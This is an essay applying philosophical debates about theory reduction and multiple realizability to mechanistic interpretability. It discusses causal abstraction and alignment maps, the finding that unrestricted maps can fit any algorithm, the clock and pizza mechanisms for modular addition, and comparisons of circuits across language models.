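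Addition in language models falls somewhere between smooth reduction and elimination, since the models mostly give the right answers but use methods that few people would recognize. New wave reductionists expected our everyday talk of beliefs and desires to fall there too. Wright (2000), in *Eliminativist undercurrents in the new wave model of psychoneural reduction*, called this conclusion premature and argued that the new wave was a disguised form of eliminativism.

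Paul Churchland gave critics some reason for that suspicion. He claimed that, even in smooth cases, a reduction shows that the new theory could displace the old one without significant loss of explanation or prediction. Endicott replies that scientists who replaced the old theory in a smooth case would only be exchanging labels, because what the theory described would still exist. If a description of a network's activations predicted everything that the label "can add" predicts, evaluators could in principle stop using the label, but the network would still be able to add.

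### Bickle's version without sentences

In *Psychoneural Reduction* (1998), Bickle restated the scheme in terms of sets. He drew on the structuralist view that a theory is a collection of mathematical structures rather than a list of sentences. Structuralists call these structures models, a usage unrelated to AI models. For the gas law, a potential model is anything with a pressure, a volume, a temperature and a number of molecules, and an actual model is one that also satisfies pV = NkT. A theory also has a set of intended applications, such as the gases physicists want the law to describe. Reducing one theory to another then means finding a suitable relation between two sets of structures.

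Bickle thought this finally got rid of bridge laws, which are sentences. Endicott answers that scientists still have to describe the structures in words. Once they say that temperature is mean kinetic energy, they are committed to a bridge law, the claim that the two expressions apply to the same things in the same amounts.

### Endicott's dilemma

New wave reductionists had a good reason to avoid bridge laws. Many philosophers think that no such laws connect psychology with neuroscience, for instance because different physical states could produce the same mental state in different creatures. If a new wave reduction doesn't need bridge laws, that objection doesn't affect it. Endicott thinks they can't avoid the objection so easily, and his argument is roughly as follows.

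1. If a reduction is smooth, the old theory's properties are identical to properties in the new theory.
2. Identical properties belong to exactly the same things, so there are true bridge laws connecting the two theories.
3. If no true bridge laws connect psychology with any physical theory, psychology does not reduce smoothly.
4. Psychology must then be at the other end of the scale, where the new theory replaces the old.

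At the smooth end, therefore, new wave reduction has the same bridge laws as Nagel's model and is open to the same objections. At the bumpy end, it is replacement, which philosophers had usually contrasted with reduction. Bickle told Endicott that the identities are consequences of a reduction, not part of it. This doesn't help much, because if the bridge laws are false, any claim that implies them is false too, including the claim that the reduction is smooth.

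The last step is weaker than the others. A theory that doesn't reduce smoothly need not be at the opposite end of the scale. Biologists, for example, revised the concept of the gene several times without eliminating it. Endicott could reply that two properties are either identical or not, so a scale of resemblance between theories doesn't provide a scale of identity between properties. However, someone can retain a revised concept without claiming that it picks out exactly what the old one did, though they have to say how much resemblance is enough.

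Endicott also doubts that anyone can build the image from the lower theory alone. Biologists arrived at the concept of the cistron by looking for a stretch of DNA that did what Mendel's genes were supposed to do, so the concept draws on both levels. If new wave reductionists give up the requirement that the image come from the lower theory alone, they are left with Schaffner's model. The concept of a circuit also draws on both levels. Wang and colleagues started with a description of a task, completing sentences with the indirect object, and looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that perform it.

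In his book, Bickle also appeals to Hooker's idea of "token reduction", which reduces particular instances of a function without reducing the general property. In *Post-Structuralist Angst*, Endicott (2001) regards this as another form of eliminativism, and a more worrying one, because it applies to functional concepts in successful sciences and not just to doubtful ones from folk psychology.

### Causal abstraction

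Causal abstraction is the closest thing to Hooker's scheme in AI research. It is a formal relation between an algorithm and a network, in which interventions on the algorithm correspond to interventions on the network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a general version in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) presents the relation as having three main ingredients.

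- The **high-level algorithm** is a set of variables, each of which has a rule for calculating it from earlier ones. It takes the same inputs as the network and gives the same outputs, with some inner variables in between.
- The **alignment map** is a reversible function that redescribes the activations in a layer as an equally long list of new quantities. A researcher assigns separate groups of these quantities to the algorithm's inner variables and may leave some unassigned.
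- An **interchange intervention** runs the algorithm on one input, called the base, but gives an inner variable the value it would have on another input, the source. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether the outputs agree.

The swap in the network is a form of activation patching, but the researcher patches the quantities defined by the map, which need not be the activations of particular neurons.

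Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and someone suggests that it first calculates S = x + y and then adds z. Let the base input be 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 9, and the source input be 7, 1 and 2, which add up to 10. S is 8 on the source input. If we set S to 8 while running the algorithm on the base input, the algorithm outputs 8 + 4 = 12, which is not the sum of either input. If we make the corresponding swap in the network, its output depends on what the swapped quantity represents.

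| What the swapped quantity represents | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| y + z | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| x + y + z | 10 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

Now suppose the network has two hidden neurons, with activations h₁ = x + y + 3z and h₂ = x + y − z, and outputs their average, which is always x + y + z. On the base, the activations are 17 and 1, and on the source they are 14 and 6. Swapping the first neuron alone gives (14 + 1)/2 = 7.5, and swapping the second alone gives (17 + 6)/2 = 11.5. Neither result is 12, so neither neuron represents S by itself.

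An alignment map can recover S from the two neurons, since (h₁ + 3h₂)/4 = x + y and (h₁ − h₂)/4 = z. The map converts the base activations to 5 and 4. Replacing the 5 with the source's 8 and converting back gives h₁ = 8 + 12 = 20 and h₂ = 8 − 4 = 4. Their average is 12, which is also the algorithm's output. The same calculation works for every base and source, so the algorithm and the network match perfectly.

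Researchers can rarely find the map by solving equations like these. In distributed alignment search, they decide how many quantities each variable gets, then train the map until the network's outputs after many swaps match the algorithm's predictions. They test the map on swaps that were not used in training. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the network's output matches the prediction.

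### Accuracy as a measure of smoothness

The two schemes correspond fairly well, though neither Hooker nor Sutter and colleagues compared them. The network's weights and activations provide T_B, and the algorithm is one way of stating T_R. The alignment map corresponds to Churchland's ordered pairs, and the image is the network as redescribed through that map. Interchange-intervention accuracy could measure how close the image is to T_R, with 100% meaning perfect retention.

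This would improve on asking whether an analogy is "strong". The measure gives a number, and it tests more than whether the answers match. A network that looked up every three-number sum in a table could get all the answers right without having to calculate x + y first, and a swap might reveal this.

Some difficulties with the measure are practical. If there are only two possible outputs, guessing will be right about half the time, so a score of 50% may indicate no match at all. A low score may also mean that the search failed to find a good map, in which case the network could still contain an algorithm of this kind.

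The comparison with Hooker has other difficulties. An evaluator who says that a model can add usually hasn't specified an algorithm, so a poor match with one algorithm isn't a reason to eliminate the label. The model may add in a different way. Distributed alignment search starts from the algorithm and trains the map to fit it, whereas new wave reductionists are supposed to build the image from the lower theory and then compare it with the original. The search is closer to Endicott's account of the cistron, in which the higher-level theory influenced how its image was built.

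### Maps that align anything

Training the map to fit the algorithm also causes a more serious problem. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if there are no limits on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under a few assumptions they consider reasonable. The two most important are that each layer keeps enough information to distinguish every input from every other, and that, for each possible output, some activations in the layer would produce it.

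These assumptions make it fairly easy to explain how a perfect match could arise. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and compute any variable of the algorithm from it. After a swap, some set of activations would make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, and the map can convert the swapped quantities into those activations. The map has then carried out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to output the result.

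The adding network above doesn't satisfy the first assumption. The inputs 2, 3, 4 and 3, 2, 4 produce the same activations, 17 and 1, but an algorithm that starts by adding y and z would calculate 7 for the first input and 6 for the second. No map could get both values from the same activations, so this algorithm can't match the hidden layer. In language models, lost information may rarely rule out an algorithm in this way. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep all the information about their inputs, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

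The proof establishes only that a suitable map exists, and finding it might require far too much data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest left the neurons as they were, so each variable had to correspond to particular neurons. The linear map could combine neurons in weighted sums, as the map for the adding network did. The non-linear map was a reversible neural network whose complexity they could vary.

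They began with a small network that receives four lists of numbers and determines whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. The trained network was right more than 99% of the time. One candidate algorithm first checks each pair and then compares the two results. With linear maps, this algorithm's interchange-intervention accuracy fell substantially in the network's third layer, which would normally be evidence about where the network does its calculations. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so that evidence disappeared. With the most complex maps, accuracy exceeded 80% even for an untrained network with random weights.

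The results did not show that every algorithm can be matched in practice. An algorithm that copies the first list and then calculates the answer in one step stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think the non-linear map was too small to recover the list, because other experiments suggested that the information was still there.

They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. For the two smallest models, the match was worse after training.

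This does not seem to measure the smoothness of a reduction. If it did, evaluators would have to retain "identifies indirect objects" for a network with random weights, which can't do the task, and would have less reason to retain it after the network was trained. A perfect match under an unrestricted map is no evidence that a network has a capability or uses the algorithm in question.

Philosophers made a similar complaint about structuralist models of reduction long before anyone trained an alignment map. Schaffner argued in 1967 that these models were too weak and would count arbitrary pairs of theories as reductions. In 1984 Carlos Ulises Moulines, himself a structuralist, wrote that without some relation between the things two theories describe, all we have is "an ad hoc mathematical relationship between two sets of structures" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The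 two sets might fit together by chance, and we would learn nothing about the world from the fit.

The problem is worse for alignment maps because researchers search for a fit, using a method that can adjust a very large number of parameters, rather than finding one by chance. Moulines's remedy was to require a relation between the two domains. For a network, this means specifying which properties of its activations could count as representing a variable and which could not. Such a claim plays much of the role that a bridge law plays in Nagel's model. So new wave reductionists may need to assume something like a bridge law from the start, and not only infer it at the end.

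### Many explanations of one network

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could check an enormous number of possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It calculates XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

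There are several ways to calculate XOR from simpler operations. One can check whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then combine the results. Or one can check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas of limited depth that give the right answers. Someone studying how the network calculates XOR would like to know which formula it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

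They looked for explanations in both of the usual ways. Starting from the network, they removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still calculated XOR perfectly. Interpreting each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two candidates, using interchange interventions to look for neurons whose activations matched each algorithm's inner variables. Both candidates matched perfectly, and together they had 159 different mappings to the network.

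When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

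They also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big for an exhaustive search, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour. This is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to logical operations on two inputs. Still, the layers they searched had only three neurons each, and nobody has done an exhaustive search in anything like a language model.

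The totals also exaggerate the disagreement between explanations. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of a network. But a network might carry out the same calculation in two places, in which case both explanations would be true. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only in whether they include a neuron that has little effect. It is more troubling that two different algorithms both passed the test perfectly.

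Whether this matters depends on what one wants from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers who only want to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is less satisfactory for an evaluator deciding whether to retain a capability label. Suppose one algorithm for a task involves the capability and another doesn't, and both match the network perfectly. The evaluator's decision would then depend on which algorithm somebody happened to test.

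### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, and the results for Pythia give this some support. The model with 410 million parameters started to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, even before training, so the match did not reflect this change. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training, and linear maps came close to one only in the fully trained model. The accuracy of the linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

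A linear restriction makes sense if networks represent information linearly, which is a common assumption in interpretability research. But researchers have found some evidence against this assumption, and causal abstraction can't easily test it if the choice of map already depends on it. Sutter and colleagues admit they have no formal justification for preferring the linear result. They also found that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even these maps may have been solving part of the task.

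One could instead report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map. Interpretability researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn a task itself, so researchers proposed checking how much it could memorise or weighing its accuracy against its complexity. They never agreed on a solution. Even so, a 95% match under a linear map seems much better evidence than a 95% match under a large neural network, particularly if the same linear map fails on an untrained model.

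Paul Churchland made a similar point about limiting conditions. A reduction is less smooth if the image resembles the old theory only under wildly false assumptions, and similarly an alignment is less impressive if it requires an elaborate map. Smoothness would then have at least two dimensions, how well the algorithm matches the network and how elaborate the map is. There is no obvious way to weigh one against the other, so the measure would rank some pairs of cases and leave others undecided.

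Testing the map on new material also helps. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, and the non-linear map's accuracy was low. It had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way of detecting their order. A researcher who claims to have found a variable for the order of the names should expect the map to work with names that weren't used in training. But the value of this test depends on the choice of new cases, since the same non-linear maps did generalize to new sentences when the names were familiar.

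None of these restrictions removes the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found, since their mappings were already simple. The researchers suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of a network it leaves out. They doubt that a preference for simplicity would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one extra neuron.

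### Comparing networks with each other

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks have the same explanation without first stating what that explanation is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if and only if every network that implements one also implements the other. Because a single network may fit many algorithms, they compare whole families of networks.

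To apply the principle, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour in question, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then compare the networks' internal representations by measuring how well a linear function can convert one into the other. If two networks use the same algorithm, each network should be no more similar to its own variant than to the other network. The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 when the comparisons are evenly split and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variant.

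Sun and Toneva tested this on a task where they knew the right answer. They designed six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two detected duplicates by counting. For each algorithm, they produced 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score could therefore distinguish networks that would have looked the same on almost any test of their answers.

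Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were more congruent with GPT-2 models than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

A graded score of this kind looks more like the new wave scale than interchange-intervention accuracy does, and it doesn't rise when the map supplies an algorithm the network lacks. But it still depends on which alignments are allowed. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that if every alignment is allowed, any network can count as an implementation of an uninformative interpretation, as one would expect from Sutter and colleagues' result. If too few are allowed, a network may be equivalent only to itself. Sun and Toneva's experiments avoid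 both extremes partly by comparing representations linearly, which is itself a choice about which maps to allow.

The score also compares one network with another, while a reduction has to connect a network with a higher-level description. Two models might be perfectly congruent because both identify indirect objects, or because both output the name that occurs once. Congruity is more useful when researchers already understand one of the models. Sun and Toneva found that a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was equivalent on this task to one with 160 million, and suggest that interpreting the smaller model would be enough. If the smaller model relies on detecting repetition, researchers could test whether the larger one does too by repeating the other name and checking for the same mistakes.

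## Multiple realization of a capability by different mechanisms

A higher-level property is multiply realized when relevantly different mechanisms, called its realizers, produce it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees. Philosophers of mind have long used the possibility of such cases, in animals and imagined robots, to argue against reduction. Sun and Toneva's comparison suggests a similar case in AI, in which GPT-2 and Pythia models complete the same sentences in different ways.

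### Putnam's and Fodor's argument

In 1967 Hilary Putnam attacked the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Humans, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their brains differ greatly. If the theory were true, they would all have to share some physical-chemical state whenever they were in pain. So would any robot or Martian that could feel pain, because the identity was supposed to hold as a matter of natural law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets the argument out like this:

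1. Distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it cannot be identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore, some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) turned the argument against reduction in general. Suppose it is a law of economics or psychology that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations. On Fodor's version of Nagel's model, reducing this law requires a physical law that P₁ situations bring about P₂ situations, and bridge laws linking S₁ with P₁ and S₂ with P₂ in both directions. His example is Gresham's law about monetary exchanges, usually stated as "bad money drives out good". Some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), others dollar bills, and others signing a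 cheque. A physical description covering them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a list of unlike things joined by "or".

A list of the physical forms that monetary exchanges take might be accurate, but Fodor thought it would make a poor bridge law for two reasons. First, a bridge law has to connect kinds, which for him are roughly the properties that appear in a science's laws, and no law of physics is about things that are wampum or dollar bills or signatures. Second, it has to cover possible exchanges as well as actual ones, including those in currencies nobody has invented. Fodor accepted that every individual exchange is a physical event, so his objection to reduction doesn't depend on anything non-physical. He also admitted that his reasons weren't conclusive, because whether the kinds of different sciences match is an empirical question.

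Applied to a capability such as addition, the argument would go as follows:

1. Reducing "can add" requires a bridge law of the form "a network can add if and only if it has P", where P is a kind in some theory of networks.
2. Networks can add by means of relevantly different mechanisms, M₁, M₂ and so on.
3. If these mechanisms have nothing relevant in common, P has to be "M₁ or M₂ or …".
4. A disjunction like this is not a kind.
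5. Therefore, no bridge law of the required form is true.

Robert Richardson cast doubt on the first step in 1979, pointing out that Nagel's derivations need bridge laws in only one direction. If every network that adds angles at suitable frequencies can add modulo 113, a researcher can derive one network's capability from its circuit, regardless of how other networks do the addition. This reply preserves the derivation, but it leaves no single lower-level kind that is identical to the capability. It also doesn't justify grouping networks with different circuits under one label.

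The argument needs the condition in its third step, because variety among realizers isn't enough. As John Bickle has emphasized, indefinitely many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, yet temperature is a textbook case of reduction. The arrangements share a mean kinetic energy, which is a legitimate property in the theory of molecules. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues' five networks used different frequencies, but all five added angles at some set of frequencies.

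The argument also depends on there being higher-level generalizations to lose. Fodor wanted to protect generalizations like Gresham's law, but Lawrence Shapiro has questioned whether multiply realized kinds have many of these. If two mousetraps share most of the properties that matter for catching mice, they aren't different realizers. If they share hardly any, few laws will be true of both, and those few will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice. "Networks that can add give correct sums" is a law of this sort. An evaluator who thinks addition is a multiply realized capability should be able to name something else that holds for all the networks that have it, such as better performance on word problems.

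### Tests for a genuine case

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, suspected that many supposed cases of multiple realization arise from describing mental states in less detail than brain states. Hunger in an octopus is the same as hunger in a human only if one ignores what each eats and how each looks for it. If one ignores as much detail about their brains, the brain states may match too. Neuroscientists routinely ignore such detail. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a map of the human cortex in 1909, compared 55 species of mammals and gave the same numbers to areas he thought corresponded. If hunger and brains are both described in fine detail, the octopus and the human differ in both. Mental states and brain states therefore match one to one at either level of detail.

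One objection is that someone could always adjust the two descriptions until they matched. Bechtel and Mundale reply that the purpose of a comparison determines how much detail is appropriate. This helps only if people decide on the purpose first, so an evaluator would have to say how finely to distinguish capabilities before finding out how many circuits there are.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro have proposed a stricter test. According to Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

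1. One classification puts A and B in the same kind.
2. Another classification puts them in different kinds.
3. The factors that lead the second classification to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them together.
4. The difference between them is distinct from the variation that the first classification already allows within the kind.

Two corkscrews of different colours fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. Two with slightly different handle lengths meet the third condition, because handle length affects how a corkscrew works, but they fail the fourth, because small differences in length are ordinary variation among corkscrews of one type. A corkscrew that pulls with a lever and a device that forces the cork out with compressed air would be a better example of multiple realization.

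These examples have fairly close counterparts in neural networks. Swapping two attention heads in the same layer, along with their connections, changes only how the heads are numbered, so it is like repainting a corkscrew. Two networks that add angles at different frequencies differ roughly as corkscrews with different handles do. To count as multiple realization, the networks would need to use different methods to compute the sum.

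### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found small networks that seem to perform modular addition by different mechanisms. Some used Nanda and colleagues' method, which the paper calls the clock, of multiplying sines and cosines to add two angles. Others averaged the points at those angles on a circle.

The average of two points on a circle of radius 1 is the point halfway between them. It lies on a line through the centre at an angle of (x + y)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos((x − y)/2)|. All pairs of numbers with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name "pizza". For a possible answer with angle z, the contributions to its logit at one frequency are, apart from constant weights:

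- **clock:** cos(x + y − z)
- **pizza:** |cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

Both formulas favour the right answer, but the pizza formula's signal weakens as the two points get further apart. It disappears if they are exactly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then the centre of the circle, which lies on every line.

The sum of 60 and 64 modulo 113 is 11. At frequency 14, the points for 60 and 64 are 178.4° apart, so the extra factor in the pizza formula is only 0.014. A network that used the pizza method at this frequency alone would hardly distinguish 11 from any other answer. At frequencies 35 and 52, the factors are 0.73 and 0.88, respectively, so a network that also used those frequencies could still get the sum right.

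This seems to pass Polger and Shapiro's test. Clock and pizza networks both perform modular addition, and whether they multiply or average is part of how they do it. They also differ in more than their choice of frequencies, which varies even among clock networks. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could determine which method it learned, and that some networks used several methods in parallel. A bridge law that equated modular addition with the clock method would be false for pizza networks.

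*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) disputes that these are different algorithms and argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. On this account, groups of neurons in both types of network respond to numbers spaced almost evenly around the circle. Each group narrows down the answer, and together the groups determine it.

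Both descriptions may be correct. If an evaluator only cares whether a network gives the right sums, the abstract algorithm matches that coarse description of the capability, and there is one realizer. By Bechtel and Mundale's standard, someone who distinguishes the clock from the pizza should also describe the capability more finely. The networks then differ in what they can do, because a pizza network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to help distinguish them. An evaluator may still have good reason to ignore differences in confidence that never change an answer, but an engineer repairing the network needs to know which method it uses.

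Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the question to other mathematical groups, such as the possible reorderings of five objects. They found that networks represented each reordering as a matrix and multiplied the matrices. Mathematicians can list the basic sets of matrices that will work. Each network learned sets from this list, but which ones it learned, and in what order, seemed arbitrary. The evidence therefore supported the claim that the networks' circuits belong to a common family, but not that they are the same circuit. Other researchers have since explained such networks differently, so even the claim of a common family depends on a disputed description.

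### Models from different developers

Toy networks can show that two mechanisms are possible, but defending capability labels requires knowing what happens in language models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The four tasks were identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which person lives in which city.

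For each task, Xu selected attention heads by what they attend to, ablated them, and measured the change in accuracy. No two of the twelve combinations of task and model shared both the same most important type of head and a similar effect from ablating it. On the indirect-object task, accuracy changed by the following percentage points:

| Ablated heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
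| Heads that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The three models may use more similar mechanisms than the table suggests. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads hardly affected accuracy but reduced the average logit gap between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore contribute in all three models. In Pythia, ablating the name movers alone slightly improved accuracy. When Xu ablated them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.6%, and the wrong name had the higher logit on average. If Pythia has backup heads like those in GPT-2 small, ablating one type of head at a time will underestimate that type's importance.

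The controls are also noisy. To check that the effects were specific to the chosen heads, Xu ablated random heads in the same layers. In a single random draw, the ablation improved OLMo's accuracy, so the effect of its S-inhibition heads looked infinitely larger. Over ten draws, random ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3, and the S-inhibition effect was about five times as large as that average.

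Another of Xu's results conflicts with earlier work. Xu reports that GPT-2 small fails the indirect-object task, ranking the right name as its top prediction on 13% of prompts and above the wrong name on 57%. Wang and colleagues found that the same model preferred the right name on over 99% of prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports about 80% accuracy. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, which uses each model only on tasks it does reasonably well, also included GPT-2 small for this task. Differences in the test sentences could explain part of the gap, but a drop from 99% to almost chance suggests a fault in the test. Xu chose words that are single tokens for the three larger models and may not have checked GPT-2's tokenizer. The larger models did well, so their results could still be sound, but a single-author study with such an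 unexplained discrepancy deserves limited weight. The low congruity that Sun and Toneva found between GPT-2 and Pythia is better evidence that model families differ.

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. For a construct such as the "for" loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that contained a loop and found the neurons that were active on all of them. A second set of prompts contained the word "for" elsewhere, for example in a comment. The proportion of the loop's neurons that were not also active for the bare word measures how much of the circuitry is specific to the construct.

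Broadly the same constructs had the most specific circuitry in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But in both languages, the circuitry was most specific at around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that what models represent is universal, but where and how they process it is not.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Both models read the same prompts, and Wilam acknowledges that the measure depends heavily on how ambiguous a keyword is. The two models could therefore agree because "for" is a common English word and "import" in a program is fairly distinctive. Wilam also used the same activation threshold for both models, so differences in the typical size of their activations might account for some of the gap between layers. Above all, a model with separate neurons for loops could process loops in many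 ways, so the study can't determine whether the two models use the same algorithm for them.

### Different circuits in one network

Multiple realization could also occur within a single network, which would be worse for reduction. Philosophers such as Terence Horgan have suggested that even one person's brain might realize the same mental state in several ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested a similar possibility in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It created 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, grammar or subject matter of the prompts, then found a circuit for each variant and checked whether that circuit also worked on another variant of the same task.

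In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. One task was to read a list of boxes and objects, then recall what a box contains. In Qwen, the circuit for recalling the first object recovered 93% of the full model's performance on that variant, but only 27% when the question was about the eighth object.

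Most of these failures are weak evidence for multiple realization. If the circuit for a complicated sentence works on a simple one but not vice versa, the complicated sentence may just need extra components rather than a different mechanism. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better candidates. They came from the indirect-object and box tasks. None came from arithmetic or sequence completion, though the study had only five pairs for arithmetic.

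The same paper describes how a search for circuits can hide multiple realization. On an equal mix of arithmetic and box questions, the standard method returned one circuit for Llama. This circuit recovered 92% of performance on arithmetic and 70% on boxes, though the circuits found for each task separately barely worked on the other task. Of the combined circuit's connections, 15% appeared only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. The result is a disjunction in Fodor's sense, "arithmetic circuit or box circuit", that looks like a single mechanism. A bridge law that mentioned this circuit would seem to refer to a kind but would actually refer to a list. The paper suggests grouping prompts by which connections matter for them before looking for a circuit in each group.

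Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count one mechanism as several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a simple copying task. After reading a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, the model has to output D. They tested tokens from four bands of training-data frequency, plus a control, and searched for a circuit three times for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

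The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences probably don't mean that the models copy rare words by a special method, because the connections found for one frequency band generally improved performance on the others too. In the four largest models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands showed that these were also interchangeable. Repeated searches with the same band also found different connections. The best explanation is that the network has several redundant routes and the search keeps some of them more or less arbitrarily.

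A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorized answer. In six networks, ablation had already shown that the rules depended on different components, and the tests detected the difference. The researchers didn't examine individual token positions or the features inside a component, so rare and common tokens might still differ there.

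They also found that the usual way of testing circuits can hide these facts. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection from a selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

The two studies reach opposite conclusions from similar evidence. In both, the most important evidence is whether a circuit works in new conditions, and the overlap between circuits is a poor substitute for it. In the study of task variants, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that both transferred and 0.55 for pairs in which only one did. It was lower, at 0.45, when neither transferred, but two circuits that share half their connections could belong to any of these groups.

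### Changes during training and with size

The components that realize a capability in a network can also change during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The attention heads that performed a function sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm remained the same. Models of different sizes developed the same abilities, and the types of components behind them, after similar amounts of training. Larger models had larger circuits, and circuit size could fluctuate considerably even when the algorithm did not change.

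Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied a simpler component, attention heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine training runs, each with a different random seed, for each of four Pythia model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In nearly all cases, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' location in the model was less consistent than their timing. Trott measured only what the heads attend to, so heads with the same attention pattern may play different roles in different models.

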